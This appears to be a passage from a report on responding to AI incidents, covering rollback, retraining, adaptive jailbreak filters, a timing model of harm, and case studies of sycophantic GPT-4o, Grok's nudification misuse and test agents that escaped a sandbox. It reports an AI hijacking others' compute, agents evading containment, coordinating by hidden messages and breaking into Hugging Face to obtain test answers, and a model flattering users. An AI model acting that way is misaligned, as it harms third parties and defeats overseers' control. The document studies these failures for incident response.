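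In one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, staff contain an incident before they know its cause. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15 percent of a model's answers are unrelated to the questions, and the share rises to about 30 percent over the next hour. When users have marked 3 percent of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a small approved list. Staff see that the faulty answers these remaining customers receive are all about biology, and by 5 a.m. they conclude that somebody has hacked the system. The chief executive is asleep, but the playbook allows the leader of the security team to shut the model down without further permission. Staff discover only afterwards that the model was responsible. A user had asked it to develop an antiviral drug, and it had hijacked other people's requests to get more computing power. The developer doesn't restore an earlier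 version, because the earlier version might do the same.

If the automatic limit in this story counts marked answers as a share of all answers, it does not take effect until roughly two hours after the trouble starts, when about 30 percent of all answers are faulty. Only about one in ten faulty answers reaches a person who can mark it, because other software uses the rest.

The security team could act that night because somebody had decided beforehand who had the authority to do so. Other industries spread this authority widely. Toyota lets any production-line worker pull a cord to stop the line, and Amazon lets customer-service staff withdraw a defective product.

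### What later work has added

Two weeks after the paper on deployment corrections, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) examined the safety commitments that leading AI companies had made that July. It found gaps, including in monitoring after release and incident response.

The basic tools for restricting access to a deployed model are now common. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the documentation of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and found that all four publish limits on how much a customer may use a model and have at least part of a system for slowing, suspending and retiring access. However, the companies also use these tools for everyday purposes such as billing and sharing out capacity. OpenAI, for example, can switch models off, but it gives customers notice before retiring one, and an emergency would leave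 no time for that.

Written plans seem to have developed more slowly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 50 percent for its escalation procedures because the company promised in its policy to develop incident procedures but did not describe existing ones. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. Incident-response playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance, so the experts apparently saw them more as an inexpensive improvement than a decisive one.

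Developers also have more to correct than they did in 2023, because a fault in an AI agent can persist in its memory, tools or outside sources of information. For example, if an attacker plants a false account number in the memory of an agent that pays invoices and the developer rolls back only the model, the agent will keep paying the attacker. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) includes memory entries, data sources and tool permissions among the things a fix may have to change. It also recommends recording which documents the model retrieved, the tool calls it made and which version was running, since investigators can't reconstruct an agent's actions from the conversation alone. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that builds detection, containment and recovery into the agent's working loop, which could limit some damage before an engineer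 intervenes.

These measures all require somebody to still control the model. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers catastrophic cases in which nobody does, building on frameworks that RAND and Apollo Research published in 2025. Containment then means interfering with whatever the system needs to run, such as data centres, networks and, in the extreme, the power supply, with enormous harm to everyone else. For accidents, such as many agents interacting faster than people can follow, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic stops that people can quickly reset, like the trading halts on stock exchanges. A system that actively resists would adapt to such stops, so Gruetzemacher plans a series of increasingly severe measures for that case.

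Gruetzemacher also insists on removing the threat before lifting containment, since otherwise the same conditions return. This applies to ordinary incidents too. A developer that unblocks questions about doses before fixing the units will have the same incident again.

### Rollback, new instructions, retraining and withdrawal

In a rollback, the developer redirects users' requests to servers running an earlier version of the model. The switch can be quick if that version is still loaded. If the company is using those servers for something else, engineers must first load the old version onto enough machines to serve everyone. A rollback also removes the update's improvements, including any safety fixes, and can break products that customers built on the new version. For example, a law firm's contracts may be too long for the old version to accept.

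Changing the model's standing instructions is simpler because the weights stay the same. The developer might add a sentence telling the chatbot to give no doses and to refer parents to a pharmacist, which engineers can write and test in an afternoon. But the model may not follow the instruction every time, and a determined user may be able to persuade it to ignore the instruction. The new sentence can also worsen answers that were already fine, such as a reply to a nurse who wants to check a calculation. If business customers write their own standing instructions, the developer's change may never reach their products.

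Retraining changes the model's weights. Engineers collect examples of the fault, write or generate correct answers, continue training the model on them, and then test the result. This is slow for a large model, and training away one fault can introduce another, so retraining is better suited to remediation than to containment. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a common method, in which people rate the model's answers, steers it away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying ability to produce them.

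Withdrawing a model is the only measure that works on any fault, even one that nobody understands, as long as the developer still controls the model. It also breaks every product that depends on the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, when few other products relied on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once many customers have built on it.

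### Filters that adapt after a few attacks

A filter is usually a separate, smaller model. An input filter checks the user's text before the main model receives it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Because the filter is separate, the developer can replace it without changing the main model.

Filters tend to do badly against attacks that were not in their training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested LlamaGuard, a widely used filter, on 100 harmful requests. The filter blocked 72 percent of them when they were in plain language, and 50, 20 and 12 percent when they were disguised in three different ways.

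In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) asked whether a developer could accept that some attacks will succeed and learn from the first few. They used six types of jailbreak, which are techniques for getting a model to give answers it was trained to refuse. They gave each defence a few examples of successful attacks of each type, then measured how often new attacks succeeded, both of the same type and in altered versions that were not among those examples. They ran the tests on three language models and averaged the results.

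All five defences began by multiplying the evidence. A language model took each observed attack and wrote variations on it with different harmful goals, 1,000 for each type. The defences used these variations, along with harmless questions, in different ways:

- retraining the filter on them;
- writing rules that match suspicious patterns of text;
- training a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts;
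- showing the filter the most similar known attacks each time it judges a new prompt;
- adding protective wording to the user's prompt.

Retraining the filter worked best. Given one example of each attack type, it cut the success rate by a factor of more than 240 for similar attacks and more than 15 for altered ones. The text-matching rules did well against similar attacks but much worse against altered ones. About 12 percent of attacks still succeeded against the filter when it was retrained without the generated variations, compared with about 1.3 percent when it was retrained with all 1,000 per type.

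All five methods increased refusals of harmless questions, though the retrained filter added very few. It might add slightly more on other questions, because its training included everyday questions from the same collection as the test.

These results are encouraging for learning from incidents, but Peng and colleagues measured how many examples a defence needs, not how many hours it takes. They also assumed that somebody can recognise a successful attack afterwards, which is often the hard part. They caution that the approach suits failures that each do little harm, because the developer learns only after some attacks have succeeded. They also warn that attackers who know how the defence adapts may design attacks around it.

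*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports how long it takes to update a filter in commercial use at Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and preparing at least 30 examples. Software then generates about 4,000 training examples in five hours and checks them in three, and retraining the filter takes another six. The update takes 16 hours in total, or 24 if the filter needs a second round of training. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours for the same work.

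Between April and June 2026, 15 new threats got past Sangfor's filter, and the automated process dealt with 14 of them. Staff took over the other, an attack in a language for which the software generated poor training examples. The updates also cut the share of harmless role-play requests that the filter wrongly blocked from 67 percent to less than 2 percent. Each update starts from the same base model, so the company can discard a bad update and go back to the previous filter. Sangfor kept a person in the process to confirm each threat, partly because an attacker might otherwise feed the filter misleading examples.

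The 16 hours start when staff begin confirming the threat, so they exclude the time before anyone noticed it. Some threats are particularly hard to notice. Yang and colleagues' system looks for unusual text and then adapts automatically, typically after two small updates. When Ming and colleagues tested it on two new kinds of harmful misinformation written in ordinary language, it detected neither and never adapted. A tenfold dose in a polite, fluent answer would probably look just as ordinary, and spotting it requires medical knowledge.

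Filters also add refusals and computing when there is no incident. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), on filters for Anthropic's Claude, reports 0.38 percent more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations and 23.7 percent more computing. A newer version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused 0.05 percent of queries in actual use. At that rate, a service that receives 100 million queries a day would refuse 50,000 of them, some correctly.

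### Where the hours go

The total harm from an incident depends on how fast it does damage and how long it lasts. If a model has *r* harmful exchanges an hour, and the developer needs *d* hours to detect the problem, *e* hours to decide what to do and *c* hours to contain it, then the number of harmful exchanges is *r* × (*d* + *e* + *c*).

Suppose there are 1,000 harmful exchanges an hour, and the developer needs 48 hours to detect the problem, 12 to decide and 6 to contain it. The table compares three improvements.

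| Improvement | Detect | Decide | Contain | Harmful exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 hours | 12 hours | 6 hours | 66,000 |
| Detect in half the time | 24 hours | 12 hours | 6 hours | 42,000 |
| Contain within one hour | 48 hours | 12 hours | 1 hour | 61,000 |
| Halve the model's use as soon as staff detect a problem | 48 hours | 12 hours | 6 hours | 57,000 |

A developer can make these improvements without knowing the cause of an incident in advance. It can speed up detection by giving hospitals a number to call, and speed up containment by keeping last month's model loaded and ready to replace the current one. It can also cap everyone's use while staff discuss how to respond, which requires no diagnosis.

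An hour saved at any stage prevents the same amount of harm, and detection matters most here only because it takes longest. A developer should therefore time all three stages before deciding where to spend money. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) proposes the time from detection to containment as one test of whether AI is safe to use in power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. The test is sensible, but because it starts at detection, it would leave out the first 48 of the 66 hours here.

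The formula assumes a steady rate. If news of a jailbreak spreads online, the last hours do much more damage than the first, which makes a fast response worth more. Some failures happen too fast for people to meet and decide what to do. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. For systems like that, people have to decide on the response beforehand and let software carry it out. The formula doesn't help when a single exchange does irreversible harm.

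### Reasons to hesitate

A company that can withdraw a model within an hour may still take days to decide whether to do so. The best reason for delay is that customers depend on the model. If a hospital uses it to sort emergency calls, switching it off could kill people. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require such customers to have a fallback, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. They also suggest exceptions to contracts that guarantee a minimum level of service, so that a developer doesn't feel pressure to restore a dangerous model to avoid a penalty.

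The fallback has to work in practice. A hospital that has dismissed its call handlers can't switch back to them on a Sunday night, even if its contract requires a fallback.

False alarms are a second reason. If a company sets its thresholds too low, staff learn to ignore the alerts and customers are interrupted needlessly. One way to choose a threshold is to compare the harm from acting with the harm it would prevent. Let *q* be the chance that an alarm is real, *H* the harm that acting now would prevent if the alarm is real, and *D* the harm that the interruption would do. Acting is worthwhile if *q* × *H* is greater than *D*, that is, if *q* is greater than *D*/*H*. If a one-night block on questions about doses would do a fiftieth of the harm it might prevent, the developer should act when the chance that the alarm is real is above 2 percent. If shutting down the whole chatbot would do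 half as much harm as it might prevent, the developer should wait until the alarm is more likely real than not. O'Brien and colleagues likewise advise a low threshold for gentle measures and a high one for severe ones.

Commercial reluctance is harder to defend. A company that withdraws its model loses revenue immediately, and customers may move to a competitor whose model has the same fault. The company bears most of *D*, while other people may bear most of *H*, so it will tend to act too late. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could share the losses through a mutual fund, as shipowners do, with rules to prevent abuse. They also recommend agreements between companies and possibly penalties for failing to withdraw a dangerous model. A mutual fund would reduce the cost of withdrawing a model but might also make careless releases cheaper, so it would need to charge careless members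 more.

### Models that the developer cannot reach

Deployment corrections don't work on stolen weights or on open-weight models, which O'Brien and colleagues exclude from their proposal. Anyone with a copy can also retrain the model, which Ansari finds can defeat its built-in safeguards. Controls outside the model may still work. Most large services run on rented computers, so the computers' owner could close the account of someone using an open-weight model for fraud. But if the model runs on a criminal's own laptop, no provider can monitor it or switch it off.

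Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, expect this problem to grow because training a model of a given ability becomes cheaper every year. They report that 29 organisations had already trained models with more computing power than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. They argue that society should also reduce the harm that widely available AI does, without trying to change the models or who has them. They call this adaptation, by analogy with climate policy, where the word means adjusting to a warmer climate. Mitigation, in climate policy, means cutting emissions, which is close to what a disaster planner would call prevention.

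One framework divides adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. In its example, a criminal uses an AI model to write spear-phishing emails, which trick particular employees into giving away access to a computer system. The criminal targets an arms manufacturer and plans to sell its secrets to a foreign state.

- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The manufacturer can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the government can make punishment likely enough to deter the criminal.
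- Defence assumes that the emails arrive and makes them less likely to succeed. The manufacturer can train its staff to recognise them, and can require a second employee's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files.
- Remedy assumes that the criminal has got in and reduces the damage that follows. The manufacturer can keep some false documents among the real ones, so that the buyer can't trust what it has bought. The government can also discourage engineers from working for the foreign state, which may need their unwritten knowledge to use the documents.

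None of these measures requires changing the AI model or knowing which one the criminal used, and they would also work against a criminal who wrote the emails by hand. However, the manufacturer has to take most of them in advance. Even the false documents, which count as a remedy, only help if they are on the server before the thief gets in. Much of this advice comes too late for the first company attacked this way, but other manufacturers could start following it within days if that company told them what had happened.

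## What companies did after three AI incidents

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) examines thousands of press reports to find out what companies and others do after an AI incident. Its counts show which responses are common, but learning how long each step took, or whether the company had prepared for it, requires a closer look at single incidents.

### Responses in 6,893 press reports

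The researchers collected 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, each with one news article. They used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to read every article and list the steps anyone had taken in response. The model found no such steps in 2,803 articles, and a formatting error removed nine more. It then gave each of the remaining 6,893 articles up to five labels from a list of 32 kinds of response. The list adds responses such as lawsuits and denials to the MIT taxonomy of mitigations, which covers measures a company can plan.

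The researchers checked both stages. A second model compared 375 of the listed steps with the original articles and judged 87 percent of them faithful. Two people also labelled 300 records without seeing the first model's choices. The researchers measured agreement between two readers as the number of labels both had used divided by the number either had used. Agreement was 0.66 between the two people, and 0.76 and 0.81 between the first model and each person, so the model agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with each other. But all three had only the category names, not their definitions, so two readers could agree and both be wrong.

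| Response | Share of records |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restriction of the system or its use | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation and other financial or market measures | 12.6–15.8% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

The ranges reflect differences between the databases, and a record can count in several rows. Restriction mostly limits harm, compensation repairs it, and an investigation is usually meant to reduce recurrence. On these figures, people neglect repair more than any other part of after-the-fact mitigation. Payments alone are rarer than the table suggests, because the same row includes measures such as removing a product from an app store.

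Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement fare after his trip, which was against the airline's rules. The airline said it would update the chatbot but refused to give him the refund, arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812.

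The table probably overstates legal action and understates internal fixes, because journalists hear about lawsuits more often than about engineers retraining a model. It probably understates avoidance too, since a company that stays silent rarely makes the news. Popchanovska and colleagues also did not measure whether any response worked or check that companies did what they announced, so a promise to improve a chatbot counts as much as an actual improvement.

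### The flattering ChatGPT update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, or prone to telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

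OpenAI staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the document had an entire section on the subject. But none of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy.

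The cause of the sycophancy was harder to foresee. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models towards high-scoring ones. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

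Before OpenAI released the update, automated tests of the model's behaviour looked fine, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the good test results and user feedback, and it released the update.

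The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Staff monitored feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began a rollback, which they spread over about 24 hours to avoid causing new faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first, and paying users later on Tuesday. The first correction came about three days after the release began, and the full rollback about five days after.

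The new instructions and the rollback were harm limitation. OpenAI could act within hours of recognising the problem because it had an earlier version to return to and a way to change the instructions for all users. It had not prepared a test for the fault or a rule for cases where testers' impressions contradict the measured results.

OpenAI did little to repair the harm beyond restoring the old model. Its account describes no attempt to find people who had acted on the chatbot's encouragement. They would have been hard to find, since a user who had quit a job that weekend might not have blamed ChatGPT. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that at least eight states have since sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. The states claim, among other things, that it gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia. Those lawsuits concern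 the chatbot's behaviour in general, so they can't show how much harm this one update did.

OpenAI put more work into recurrence reduction. It began testing for sycophancy before releases and committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour, even if nobody could measure the problem exactly. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the update that caused this incident because it expected the effect to be subtle. In *2nd May 2025*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025), who had called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", compared the longer one to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails.

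"Failed prevention" is a fair description of the decision to release the update. The best evidence is that OpenAI had no test for the fault, though it had named the fault in its own rules and could have measured it. The testers' doubts are weaker evidence, because they were vague and OpenAI does not say how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. But the description doesn't cover the rollback, a separate job that OpenAI did reasonably fast. If engineers had needed to retrain the model before correcting it, people would have been taking its advice for much longer.

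### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, built into his social network X. In late 2025, reports emerged that people were using it to undress women and children in photographs. The law firm Simmons & Simmons writes in *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* that users could get realistic images of this kind by prompting the chatbot.

The use of Grok to undress people in photographs was easy to foresee. Apps for doing this had existed for years, and British law already required X to protect people from illegal content. The misuse was also common. According to Computer Weekly, the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53 percent of the images, and 81 percent of those people presented as women. Such an image isn't necessarily illegal,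 but a tester who tried the tool on ordinary requests from X would have found the problem very soon.

X first acted against individual posts and users. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Probed by UK Over Grok’s Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that by 12 January X was saying it removed illegal content and suspended accounts. X can remove an image only after somebody has posted it, when others may already have copied it, and suspending one user's account leaves the tool available to everyone else.

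xAI restricted the tool itself late on 14 January, 20 days after the start of the period that AI Forensics studied. Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026) reports that the company limited image editing for all Grok users. According to Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases* (2026), the changes reportedly covered Grok's public posts but not the Grok assistant on X, and relied partly on blocking by country. The next morning, people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still make images of real people in swimwear.

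All these steps limited harm, and the restriction also made new images less likely. None compensated the people in the pictures. X could delete posts and suspend accounts at once because social networks do this every day, but it apparently had no comparable plan for Grok's image tool. Engineers can usually switch off a feature in far less than 20 days, so most of the delay probably came before anyone decided to do it.

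Regulators pressed the company during those weeks. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's online safety law, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. Ireland's regulator was discussing Grok with the European Commission, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026). Britain's data protection regulator said on 7 January that it had also contacted X and xAI. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom can fine X up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater (Cress and McMahon, *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*, 2026).

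The restriction came two days later. The timing suggests that pressure from regulators helped, though X was also facing public anger and the sources don't show which mattered more. When xAI announced the limits, Ofcom called them "a welcome development" and continued its investigation into what had gone wrong. It treated stopping the harm and assigning responsibility separately, as incident planners recommend.

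An Italian regulator had acted more directly in 2023, after a data breach at ChatGPT, by ordering OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. Popchanovska and colleagues report that OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy until it had fixed several violations. An order like this can stop the harm before an investigation ends, but it also takes the service away from everyone using it properly. With Grok, regulators could avoid much of that disruption by restricting one feature.

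The European Union has since tried to prevent this kind of harm by banning "nudification" apps. The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, began to apply in December 2026, according to the European Commission. The dates alone don't establish that Grok was the reason for the ban.

Musk explained the incident differently, saying that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" might sometimes do something unexpected and that the company would then fix the bug immediately. That explanation would fit an attack that nobody at xAI had thought of, not a tool that was doing roughly what large numbers of users asked.

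Grok is therefore the clearest failure of prevention among the three cases. xAI could have limited the editing of real people's photographs before the release, since the restriction it eventually adopted didn't depend on anything learned from the incident. A company can reasonably treat the few people who get past a good filter as residual risk, but not a very common use of its product. Whether X also broke the law is a separate question. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) notes that Ofcom is examining whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes, which would help show how hard X had looked for risks.

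### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The test ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Agents running on the models got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data, because they expected to find the test answers there. Most of the activity came from an internal prototype, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI also sold to customers.

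OpenAI had received several warnings. Its August technical report traces them to May, when agents in other training runs began leaving one another messages on an internal server. By 26 May some had used that server to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about the agents. The staff on call linked the alert to the test but advised that there was no need to stop the test.

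The server failed on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise how significant the messages were. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

| Date in July 2026 | What people did |
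|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 | A security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI connected the two events, told Hugging Face, stopped the test and cut off network access |
| 21 | OpenAI told the public |
| 23 | OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work using the prototype's family of models |
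| 25 | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype |
| 29 | OpenAI found and shut down one more version |

OpenAI contained the agents about a day after the 19 July alert, but 12 days after they reached the internet and 23 days after the 27 June alert. Hugging Face, the victim, did the most to limit the harm. KQED reports that it noticed and stopped the intrusion without outside help, several days before OpenAI realised that its test was responsible. By then Hugging Face had also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

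Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials, and OpenAI rebuilt its damaged systems and contacted other organisations whose services the agents had used. OpenAI (2026) reports that it also helped Hugging Face investigate and gave Hugging Face's security staff access to its models to strengthen their defences. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI could help secure those datasets, but nobody could undo the earlier access.

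To make a recurrence less likely, OpenAI expanded its use of software that checks a model's reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the software finding something worrying. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. This reverses the decision of 27 June, when the test kept running because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. OpenAI says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but engineers who know exactly what went wrong can easily build a system that would have caught it, and the next incident may look different.

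OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, security alerts and staff on call. But the plan lacked a protocol for models that pursue their task in ways nobody intended, and responders treated the early signs as ordinary security problems. OpenAI is now adding thresholds for this behaviour and specifying who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart.

### METR's investigation

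OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. They published their report in August, on the same day as OpenAI's own. They found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The public had previously heard of only one or two agents.

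The investigators therefore corrected an important fact, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This period includes the break-in but leaves out the warnings in May and June, the server failure, and OpenAI's response after 19 July. The main public account of those events is OpenAI's own. An investigation meant to improve the response to incidents would need to cover the whole period from the first warning until the last copy of the model was under control.

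### Lawsuits and the EU's questions

Fifteen states soon sought answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Alabama went further on 24 August and issued a subpoena, a legal demand for information.

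California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He points out that OpenAI puts safeguards in the models it releases but removes them for testing. He also alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations.

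California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing but had made only 27 public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If so, other developers missed the chance to learn from most of these incidents. The two sides also seem to differ on who noticed the problem. The complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, while OpenAI's technical report says an internal alert started its investigation.

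OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. According to Boone, a spokesperson said the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident. Both points may be true, but they don't answer the complaint, because neither other companies' faults nor later improvements show that OpenAI took reasonable care.

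California wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, which would be recurrence reduction. It also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the alleged violations, and pay a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would total $400,000. The court may count them differently, but for a company of OpenAI's size the orders could well matter more than the penalty.

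The European Commission's AI Office has asked OpenAI for information about its security, outside evaluations and monitoring. It sent similar questions to Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this the first test of the EU's AI rules. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report.

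Formal investigations could begin in December 2026 and lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still considering the companies' answers.

### Whether a model under test is deployed

Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies to these events, with some arguing that its research exemption covers such tests. Public descriptions of the incident also differ on this point. Pennsylvania's attorney general said OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, while OpenAI says it never intended to release the prototype.

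A deployed system, as defined earlier, is one in use outside the team that built it. The prototype doesn't clearly meet this definition, since OpenAI used it only for internal research. GPT-5.6 Sol was deployed as a product, but the copies in the test ran without the product's safeguards. The break-in was an AI incident either way, because developing an AI system led to actual harm.

Whether a system can affect outsiders matters more for planning a response than whether the company has released it. A test is in some ways easier to stop than a product, because the developer controls every copy and no hospital or other customer depends on it. Pausing the test on 27 June would have delayed OpenAI's research somewhat, so even a fairly small chance of serious harm would have justified the pause. But a test is harder to monitor because no customers can report problems. User feedback helped OpenAI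 notice the flattering version of ChatGPT within days, while at Hugging Face the first outsiders to notice the agents were the people the agents were attacking.

Developers have to switch off safeguards to measure a model's dangerous abilities, so treating every test as a deployment should not rule out such tests. But they need at least as much supervision as a product gets, because with the usual safeguards off, preventing harm depends more on isolating the model and having people watch it.

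The break-in was a failure of prevention, and largely a failure of recurrence reduction after an earlier event. The software weaknesses that let the agents out were previously unknown, and OpenAI may not have been able to find them all in advance. But by July it had good evidence that agents would look for a way out and share what they found. After the server failed, staff closed the routes they knew about and restarted the test without understanding the agents' messages to one another. The agents found another route in about a day. If OpenAI had kept the test off until someone understood the messages, the intrusion at Hugging Face might never have happened.

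## What laws and company policies require in advance

OpenAI's incident plan in July 2026 had no protocol for agents that pursued their task in ways nobody intended. Since 2025, several governments have adopted rules that could lead developers to plan more thoroughly. But the firmest of these rules mostly concern reporting, and a report to the authorities doesn't by itself stop harm or help the people harmed. The table compares what the main laws and policies require for each part of after-the-fact mitigation.

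| | Legal force | Harm limitation | Repair | Recurrence reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's National Emergency Response Plan | Binds officials, with some duties for the organisation involved | Response plans, drills, immediate action | Relief, compensation, rebuilding | Investigation and proposals for improvement |
| China's guidelines for generative AI services | Guidance for companies | Response teams, drills, suspension of the service | Restoring the service | Audits and updated procedures |
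| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way of complying with a binding law | Restriction or withdrawal if the risk becomes unacceptable | None | Report on causes and corrective measures |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published account of how the developer would respond | None | No specific duty after an incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Much as in California | None | Much as in California |
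| US AI Action Plan | Federal policy, with no duties for developers | Government response plans, with gaps in late 2025 | None | No review process in late 2025 |
| Company safety frameworks | Mostly voluntary | General promises, few public details | No promise of compensation | Revisions of the framework |

Only China's national plan, which covers emergencies of every kind, provides for compensating victims. AI-specific rules offer them almost nothing, so victims would have to rely on ordinary liability law or the company's goodwill.

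### China's emergency plan and AI guidelines

Chinese emergency management has four phases, like the American governors' scheme, but none is devoted to mitigation. The National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024), known in English as the Emergency Response Law, lists them in order as prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

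In February 2025 China's CPC Central Committee and State Council issued a new National Emergency Response Plan (*国家突发事件总体应急预案*). The plan mentions AI security once, in a long list of things officials should monitor that also includes earthquakes, infectious diseases and food safety. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI. But the plan does not list AI among the kinds of emergency it covers. Officials would probably have to classify an AI incident as something else, such as an information security incident, which the plan counts as a type of accident.

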